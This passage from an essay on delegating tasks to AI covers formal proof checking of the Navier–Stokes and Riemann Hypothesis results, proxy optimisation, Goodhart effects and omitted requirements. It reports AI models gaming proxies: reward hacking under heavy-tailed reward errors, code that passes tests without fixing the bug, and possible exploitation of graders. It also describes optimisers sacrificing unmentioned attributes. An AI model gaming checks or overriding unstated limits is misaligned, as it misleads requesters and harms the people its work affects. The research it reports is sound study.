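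In the Navier–Stokes work, Bastounis and colleagues found several estimates that differ between the paper and the Lean code. One concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in one fixed, slanted direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. The paper states that the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F. The closest theorems in the Lean code use the first m + 5.

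The difference comes from how each argument adds up an infinite series. One can write F as a sum of waves, with one wave for each pair k of whole numbers. Each step changes the size of a wave by some power of (1 + |k|), where |k| measures how rapidly the wave oscillates:

1. Undoing N can enlarge the wave by up to one power.
2. Taking m derivatives of the result can enlarge it by m more.
3. Knowing that F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives shrinks it by m + 4 powers.

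What remains is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. Summed over a two-dimensional grid of waves, such terms give a finite total whenever the power is below −2, so four extra derivatives suffice. The Lean proof uses five and gets (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, which also has a finite sum. The paper therefore claims slightly more than the kernel checked. This calculation gives no reason to think the paper is wrong, but a mathematician who used its estimate in other work would be relying on something no computer had verified.

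Another estimate, for the effect of the fluid's pressure, differs in both its proof and its bound. The Lean version depends on a quantity that does not appear in the paper's version, and the researchers say the two are hard to compare.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is secure. The written paper still needs ordinary refereeing because Lean's kernel has not checked its lemmas and intermediate steps.

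Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for any computer program whether it will ever stop. A faithful translation requires resolving those ambiguities, and no algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. The theorem doesn't rule out a person or a program checking a particular paper against particular code.

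### How much of the code a person has to read

The usual argument for formal proof is that a requester has to read only the statement and its definitions. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two on top of Mathlib, while Anthropic's proof of it has 13 million lines. If a person can check the statement and definitions and a computer can check the proof, the proof's length hardly matters.

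The length of the part people must check depends on the library. Human experts check Mathlib's definitions carefully, so Buzzard thinks it can be trusted. But it doesn't yet define everything mathematicians talk about. When Buzzard wrote, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, relied on more than 10,000 lines of additional code because Mathlib lacked some of the concepts.

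The classification of finite simple groups shows how this affects a finished proof. Groups describe symmetries, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification lists every finite simple group. All but 26, called the sporadic groups, fall into a few infinite families. The company Axiom announced that its system had produced a formally verified proof of the classification in 2026.

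The statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines from the rest of the library. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He wrote that by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

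### When a proof is evidence for its statement

A proof can help check the definitions in its own statement, as Buzzard's faulty Fermat shows, even though the proof is only as meaningful as that statement. A mistake in a definition often makes a theorem false, and a false theorem has no proof. Suppose the definition of one sporadic group contained an error and described some other group. The real group would then be missing from the list, so "Every finite simple group is on this list" would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

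The test would expose a list that was too short, but a list that was too long could pass. If the definition of one infinite family accidentally admitted every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true. To catch that, the theorem would also have to state that everything on the list is a finite simple group. A provable statement can still be too weak, like Lahiri's specification, which an empty list satisfied.

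A proof's value as evidence also depends on whether people already knew the theorem was true. The formula for misread requests applies here too. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose that 10% of formal statements contain a mistake that changes their meaning. For a theorem that mathematicians have already proved on paper, a system might prove 80% of the faithful statements and 10% of the mistaken ones, because most of those are false. For a hard open problem, it might prove 2% of the faithful statements and 30% of the mistaken ones, because some mistakes make a problem easy.

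| | Theorem already proved on paper | Hard open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken statements, before any proof | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of proving a faithful statement | 80% | 2% |
| Chance of proving a mistaken statement | 10% | 30% |
| Mistaken statements among those proved | 1% | 63% |

A successful proof makes the classification's statement much more credible because mathematicians had long accepted the theorem. But for an open problem, a successful proof can make the statement less credible, as happened with many of Aletheia's answers to Erdős's problems. A requester therefore needs another reason to trust the statement of an open problem.

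### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis was an open problem of this kind. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number and returns another, and is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it as 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ.

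The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In the same project they used these functions to prove a classical result, Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Badly wrong definitions would probably have made that theorem unprovable, so there was evidence for the definitions before anyone tried to use them on a theorem that had not yet been proved.

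Mathlib's statement is also short. In words, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one and the statement excludes that point. A number theorist can check these conditions in a few minutes and then look at how the library defines ζ.

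The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. To confirm that the code proved the intended statement, the communities put Mathlib's version of it in a separate file that imported nothing from Alpöge's code, and two independent tools found that his theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers then accepted the exported proof. Two of them have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

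The separate file addresses the problem of names and redefinitions. A reader who trusts the comparison tools needs to inspect only Mathlib's definitions, not those in the 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled out another kind of tampering by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files, byte for byte, with the official copies. He also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo and explained why the five main theorems mean what they should.

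Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, made by the company whose model produced the proof. This matters less than it would if Claude had judged the mathematics, because the checkers are conventional programs and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the runs.

For someone who wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, both gaps are about as narrow as anyone has made them for a result of this size. A readable explanation is taking longer. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions in classical terms, but it does not yet prove any of them outright. He lists what still has to be written up. A shortened version of the formal proof followed on 25 November.

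International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a complete account for human readers. The mathematician James Maynard said nobody yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predated AI.

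## Optimising the wrong quantity

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, but most delegated work has no such end point. People ask for the cheapest plan or the fastest program, and the AI needs a number to rank the acceptable answers by. When the thing that matters would take years to appear or cost too much to observe, requesters fall back on a proxy that somebody already records. The council in the bus example counted minutes at the stop, and drug trials often measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

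People usually have good evidence for a proxy when they adopt it, because past answers with high scores tended to be better. But nobody picked those answers for their scores. An AI that searches thousands of options for the highest score also finds the options whose scores most overstate their quality.

### The best of 1,000 options

Suppose every option has a true value V, which nobody can see, and a visible score U = V + X, where X is the gap between the two. V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options.

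1. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is about 3.24 on average. A requester who could see V directly would get that much.
2. The score adds two independent standard normal quantities, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 scores is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58 on average.
3. V and X vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The winner's expected value is 4.58 / 2 = 2.29.

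The same steps give the figures for smaller and larger searches.

| Options searched | Value of the best option | Value of the top-scoring option | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 6.88 |

Searching more options still helps here, since the value of the chosen option keeps rising. But its shortfall from the best option grows too, from 0.45 with ten options to 1.42 with a million, and the score overstates its value by more as the search widens.

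The reassuring part of this result depends on the normal curve, which makes extreme gaps very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme result shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the gap is heavy-tailed, a huge score nearly always comes from an enormous gap rather than a high value plus a moderate gap. For example, if value is normal but the gap follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with far more common extremes, the expected value of the top-scoring option falls from about 0.4 when there are ten options to below 0.01 when there are 1,000, which is hardly better than picking at random.

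Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general for options that score above a threshold. If value and gap are independent, and the gap has a sufficiently heavier tail than value, raising the threshold brings the expected value of the options above it back to the average of all options. If the gap instead has a light enough tail, as the normal curve does, and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which they quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

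Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard way to train language models. Developers build a reward model from people's ratings and train the language model to score well on it. They also penalise the language model for straying from its original behaviour, partly to limit the harm from errors in the reward. This penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. To raise its average reward by 10, a model could get an undeserved reward of 1,000 on one answer in 100, or of 1,000,000 on one answer in 100,000. The second option changes its behaviour less, and if the tail is heavy enough, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the undeserved rewards get larger and rarer. The average reward can then rise without limit while the answers become no more useful.

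Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails. They caution that their reassuring result requires error and value to be independent, which is probably not true in practice, and that future reward models may have heavier tails. A requester can't easily check for heavy tails in advance, because ordinary samples rarely contain the extreme cases that a strong optimiser will look for. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for inputs with unusually high rewards.

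### Predicting cost to find need

A gap can also affect the same people every time. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

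The programmes are expensive, so a health system wants to find the patients who would benefit most. This requires estimating what the programme would change for each person. Health systems instead assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and the algorithm uses the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of sickness. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* calls past spending a common benchmark for medical need.

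The algorithm did its stated job of predicting costs well, and did it equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, notes. Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with equal scores were equally ill, using records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015 that covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

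The hospital's system automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. A Black patient had to be considerably sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
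|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal access to care, so the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White one. Anyone who checked the algorithm against actual costs would have found little wrong with it. Even a perfect forecast of cost would have reproduced the bias, because the lower spending was real.

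*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to the journal *Science*'s summary of the paper, changing the algorithm so that it no longer uses cost in place of need eliminates the racial bias in predicting who needs extra care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the case, credits the original study with showing that a more direct measure of need makes the selection more accurate as well as fairer.

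These figures come from one hospital, though Obermeyer and colleagues consider the algorithm typical of its industry. A count of chronic conditions reflects a patient's need better than their medical bill does, but it doesn't show whether a dedicated nurse would help that patient, which is what the health systems wanted to know.

### Code that passes its tests

Software developers can use automated tests as a quick proxy for code quality. The maintainers who decide what enters a shared project need code that passes those tests, but they also need it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and not break something elsewhere.

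METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), it gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had missing or faulty documentation. The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of these four. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete the tasks.

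The larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions to 500 real software problems with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers' judgement is therefore noisy, so METR divided every score by that 68% to correct for it. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 50%.

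After that correction, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half the changes that passed the tests. Some changes violated the project's style or standards, and some broke other code. In the most serious cases, the change passed the tests without fixing the reported problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers revise their code after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools.

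Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* observes that tests written for one change can reject other valid solutions. METR checked a small sample of changes that had failed the automated grader and found a valid one for only one of 27 problems, so in its data this error was much smaller than the opposite one.

If optimising harder widens the gap, newer models should improve more on tests than on maintainers' approval. METR found a trend in that direction, with automated scores rising 9.6 points a year faster, but the evidence is weak. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sample also ends with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. In an online discussion of the data, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one commenter objected that the sample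 leaves out the later Claude Opus models, which most people considered a clear improvement.

In June 2026 the AI coding company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark that covers newer models. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects built the tasks by hand, spending more than 40 hours on each. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) explains that the maintainers turned their reasons for rejecting code into grading rules, including rules about speed and about how much of the project a change may touch. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). The tasks are much harder than METR's, so this score can't show whether the gap between passing tests and getting maintainers' approval has grown or shrunk.

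FrontierCode's rules are a better proxy than a test suite, but still a proxy. METR warned in 2025 that developers who push up scores on automatic grading may make models better at exploiting the grader without making them more useful. Models could learn to exploit the maintainers' written rules in the same way if developers start training on them.

### Two rejected research papers

Research is harder to grade than code because the requester often can't say beforehand what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got around this by relying on people who had already worked on the question for months. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect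 when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage, separate credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

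The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one software bug that the researchers had to patch. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers found no cheating. The agents started with more appealing claims but dropped them when the results contradicted them.

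The original authors objected to how the agents approached the question. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, close to the authors' own first attempts, then abandoned the ambitious ones after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

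An AI reviewer had told the agents about faults like this. Each agent could send it drafts, and in about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. This made individual sentences more accurate but left less and less of the original question answered. The AI reviewer had raised many of the faults that human reviewers later considered decisive, but it listed them among many small complaints, and the agents gave them all about the same weight.

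One possible remedy is a more reliable AI reviewer that developers could train agents to satisfy. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their study cannot show whether they already have such a reviewer, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got both right.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

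### The strongest chess engine as a partner

Computers have long been better at chess than any person, and the quality of a chess move is unusually easy to measure. The best move by the usual measure can still be the wrong one for the purpose. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used versions of chess in which a strong player and a weaker one play on the same side. Engines built to find near-optimal moves were inadequate partners for weaker engines, because the strong engines' designers had not allowed for other players' mistakes.

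For example, in an invented position, move A wins 90% of the time if the partner finds the one good follow-up, and 20% of the time otherwise. Move B wins 70% of the time after any sensible continuation. A strong engine would find the follow-up itself, so it rates A higher. If the partner finds it only 30% of the time, A wins 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% of games, so B is much better.

The researchers then developed three methods for building engines that take a weaker partner into account. In the shared games, these engines did better than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were other engines, so the result may not carry over fully to people. But it does show that an engine's strength alone differs from its strength with a weaker partner, a difference that a rating based only on solo games would not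 capture. A person who asks a superhuman system for a plan and then has to carry it out is in much the same position as the weaker partner.

### What mathematicians want from a solved problem

Mathematicians have begun to argue about whether solving problems was ever the right quantity to optimise in their subject. In a lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October 2026, reported by the Indian Express, Terence Tao argued that solving problems is a means to wider ends, and that further "blind optimization" of it alone was now harming the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people exploring a landscape but are not the destination. On this view, the failed attempts and partial results along the way can be worth more than the solution, and an AI that solves a problem too quickly may prevent the ideas people would have had while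 working on it.

For most of the history of mathematics, this distinction made little difference. A person could rarely solve a famous problem without developing ideas that others could use, so the number of hard problems solved was a good proxy for progress. An AI can now solve a problem without giving an explanation that people can follow. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a result also contributes through the intuition and techniques it offers, and doubted whether a proof that nobody can understand should count.

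Others can reply that knowing a theorem is true is valuable in itself, and useful even to people who can't follow the proof. Number theorists have published many results that assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Once somebody proves it, by whatever means, those results will hold without the assumption, and a mathematician who wanted to know whether to trust one of them will have the answer they asked for.

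Adamczewski and Bloom defend open problems as a measure of AI because success on them shows whether a system can advance the frontier of a field. They describe AI's solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, as a watershed, but concede that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, with solutions that slightly modified well-known techniques. A tally that counts both kinds of solution equally is a poor measure of progress, whether progress means new ideas or important truths.

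Tao also argues that fewer people may spend years on a question once somebody has answered it. Mathematicians can still look for a better proof, or extract ideas from the machine's proof as they have always done with difficult papers. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, says that OpenAI's internal model has already "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. Nobody has yet measured how many new ideas the AI proofs of 2026 have produced or prevented.

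## Considerations the requester never mentioned

A requester who counts passed tests or solved problems has written the proxy down, so anyone who doubts it can object. But requesters also leave considerations out. The council in the bus example never mentioned keeping the hill village's service, so a colleague reading its request would have seen nothing to object to.

### Omissions and errors

Suppose a hospital is moving 30 patients to a new building and asks an AI for a plan. The AI writes 200 lines about ambulances, staff, medicines and records. Every line is correct, but none mentions oxygen for the journey. A nurse reading line by line would notice an ambulance booked for the wrong date by checking the calendar, but she reaches the end of this plan without an objection. To find the gap, she has to put the plan aside, ask what each patient needs between the old bed and the new one, and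 then check that the plan covers it.

Unlike an error, an omission doesn't appear in the answer, so anyone looking for omissions needs to list what matters based on the purpose of the task. A list based on the answer will leave out the same considerations, and so will criteria based on the request.

Software testers have the same difficulty, since a test can't run code that nobody wrote. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* reviews 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace, in which software did something nobody wanted. NASA teams judged that extra code could have averted 22 of them (40%). Prokop asks how testers could discover such errors if they test only against the requirements or the existing code. She recommends random and abnormal inputs, and tests in conditions as close as possible to real flight.

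One of her examples is a 2007 incident at the International Date Line, during the F-22 fighter's first deployment. She doubts that anyone would have written a requirement for the software's calculations to account for crossing that line. She thinks requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would need to be to prevent many of these errors. Her figure of 40% depends on hindsight, though, and after an accident it is easy to name the code that would have prevented it.

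### Missing requirements on Voyager and Galileo

In 1993 Robyn Lutz traced the origins of errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She classed 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. The blog post *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises her paper of the same name.

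For each error, Lutz identified the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it and the weakness in working methods that had made the mistake more likely. In about half of the safety-related cases (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the necessary function but performed it wrongly. In others, an operation was missing, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or a limit had the wrong value. All these faults arose mainly because people had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Faults where the software connected to other components came mostly from poor communication between teams.

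Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements (not of all 209 errors) involved a missing requirement, so many dangerous faults began well before anybody wrote code. Errors that did not threaten safety came more often from the design stage.

The engineers caught these errors by testing the whole system before the software went into use, but such testing doesn't expose every missing requirement. Lutz and Mikulski write in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment. Accident reports may also understate the problem. Nancy Leveson of MIT studied spacecraft accidents and found that several investigations implicated the software without examining how people had developed it.

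### What an optimiser does with unmentioned attributes

A plan that somebody draws up by hand often leaves things out without harming them, because the planner has no reason to touch them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when a thorough optimiser will touch them. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The requester cares about several attributes of the world. Each is a number with a lowest possible value, and more of any one is better if the others stay the same.
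- The attributes compete for shared resources, so beyond some point nobody can raise one without lowering another.
- The request mentions some of the attributes but not all. The AI receives a formula that rises with each attribute it mentions, and the formula never changes.
- The AI changes the world step by step until the formula is as high as the resources allow. It has no other connection to what the requester wants.

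If this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum at the end.
2. Lowering it a little frees some resources and leaves the formula unchanged.
3. Spending those resources on a mentioned attribute raises the formula.
4. So the formula had not reached its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the process had finished.

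The AI doesn't need any hostility to the unmentioned attributes for this to happen.

A low value for an unmentioned attribute may be harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the outcome is bad. Their condition concerns the states that the resources allow and that give the requester at least some level of utility u. For every u, the set of these states must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, and some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, optimisation eventually pushes the requester's utility below any given level. If it doesn't hold, at least one incomplete formula can be optimised without that result.

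They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement in the formula the system maximizes because the others are harder to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. In their simulation the same thing eventually happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

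### Food and water

Suppose a relief camp receives 100 lorry-loads of supplies a day, x of food and y of water, so that x + y = 100, and its utility is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the supply of either adds 0.69 to utility, and utility falls without limit as either approaches zero. Headquarters asks an AI to deliver as much food as possible and doesn't mention water.

| Food (x) | Water (y) | Utility |
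|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

If the camp starts with 20 loads of food and 80 of water, the request is sensible. A human dispatcher might switch 30 or 40 lorries from water to food before drivers' contracts and loading times prevented any more changes. The camp would then have about as much food as water and would be better off. Even with 80 loads of food and 20 of water, it would be no worse off than at the start.

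A stronger optimiser finds a way round the contracts and the loading times and keeps converting water deliveries into food deliveries. Each conversion harms the camp more than the last. Going from 50 loads of food to 60 raises the requested quantity by 20% and lowers utility by 0.04. Going from 99 to 99.99 raises it by 1% and lowers utility by 4.6, more than a hundred times as much. The dispatcher followed the same request as the AI, but the dispatcher's limits protected the water. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works on limiting how powerfully an AI optimises when its objective is faulty.

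### Relaxing the assumptions

One change to the model is to have the AI hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level. Suppose the camp uses only 80 of its 100 loads, 40 for food and 40 for water. With water fixed at 40, the AI can raise food to 60, which raises utility from 7.4 to 7.8. Any gain in food is then a real gain, because water doesn't fall. But if all 100 loads are already in use, the AI can't add food without cutting water. It also has to protect things that nobody listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is difficult when there are many of them and they are unknown.

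Another change is to let the requester revise the formula at regular intervals. This isn't enough if the AI may be wasteful, since it could destroy a lot of water for a tiny gain in food before the next review, and the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the AI gives up no more of an unmentioned attribute than its gain requires. At each review, the requester asks for whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resources. With 20 loads of food and 80 of water, one more load of food adds about 1/20 and one more of water about 1/80, so the requester asks for food. At 50 loads each, the gains are equal and the requester stops. This helps as long as the AI changes the world slowly relative to how often the requester reviews the formula. Combining both changes, with a suitable choice of attributes at each review,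 leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a requester who revises the formula has to measure every attribute and its effect on utility. Someone who could do that would have little need for an incomplete formula. In the camp, for example, somebody has to think of water before they can compare it with food.

Neth also finds the original theorem weaker than it looks. The harm depends on how low an unmentioned attribute can go, and a floor can prevent it. If a standing rule guarantees ten loads of water, the strongest optimiser has to stop at 90 loads of food, where utility is 6.8. The theorem also covers only the long run, not how soon things go wrong. And its compactness condition excludes requesters for whom things can get only so bad, although proxies can plainly fail them too. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was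 favourable overall but recorded a reviewer's concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

Neth replaces compactness with a simpler condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and any possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, optimising the incomplete formula will eventually leave the requester worse off than doing nothing. The camp meets this condition, because no quantity of food makes up for having no water. Many ordinary requests meet it too, since people usually have something they would badly miss and didn't think to mention.

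Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when things start getting worse. The requester then needs only a general sense of whether life is improving, and an AI that will let itself be switched off. People in the camp would soon complain to headquarters if they were thirsty, but they might not notice in time if the wells were slowly becoming contaminated.

### Criteria that change as people see answers

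In the model, the requester has a complete and settled set of wishes, and the difficulty is putting all of them into the request. Real requesters often haven't yet worked out what they want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) documents this in nine software practitioners who use language models at work.

Participants had to judge a language model's attempts to pick out the names in 100 tweets, using EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for a good answer. They could edit the suggestions or add their own criteria. EvalGen then wrote small automatic tests for each criterion while participants marked answers good or bad, and it kept the tests that agreed best with their marks. The researchers asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

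Participants found out what their criteria were by marking the answers, even though they needed criteria to mark them. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answer, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often that happened, both wanted to require only that *most* items be proper nouns. Another became unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count once the hash sign was gone, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

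Participants also used similar wording to mean opposite things. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags in the results, but one participant wanted the model to ignore #Nike entirely, and another wanted it to return "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same test, which checked for the hash character and suited only one of them. The nine participants later rated how well the tests agreed with their marks, giving scores from 1 to 6 out of 7, with an average of 3.8.

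A study of nine people working on a supplied task for about an hour can't show how common criteria drift is. In the proper-noun case, the participants may have realised that their rule had been too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do. A requester who keeps adjusting their standard to match the answers will accept more and more of them, whether or not the answers meet the requester's needs.

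Fixing the criterion before seeing any answers would prevent that lowering of standards, but the criterion would then leave out everything the requester had yet to discover. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. That is easy with tweets, but a government that asks for one power grid plan has only one answer to look at, and may learn what its request left out only after building the grid.

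The tweet task also made omissions unusually easy to find. EvalGen displayed each tweet beside the model's answer, so a participant could see when a name was missing from the answer. Few delegated tasks come with a source that contains everything the answer should include.

### Tests of unstated requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether AI agents respect requirements that the user doesn't state. In each of its 205 scenarios, a simple-looking request conceals a complication. The unstated requirements concern matters such as accessibility, privacy and the risk of catastrophe. In an invented case of this kind, a user asks an agent to share a folder of holiday photos with a neighbour, but the folder also contains a scan of the user's passport. The agent could find the scan by looking inside the folder, just as agents in the study could discover every hidden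 requirement by exploring the simulated environment.

The study tested 16 models, and the best passed 48.3% of the scenarios. It dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later that year, which may do better. A language model simulated the surroundings, which could have introduced errors.

*AM-Bench* (October 2026) compares agents on clear and unclear versions of tasks. Agents respected constraints less well when the request left them unclear, and they seldom asked for clarification. The paper advises users to state which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, rather than rely on the agent to infer these limits from the goal. For example, permission to read a report should not imply permission to open the records behind it. The advice is sensible but untested, and it works only for limits the user has thought of.

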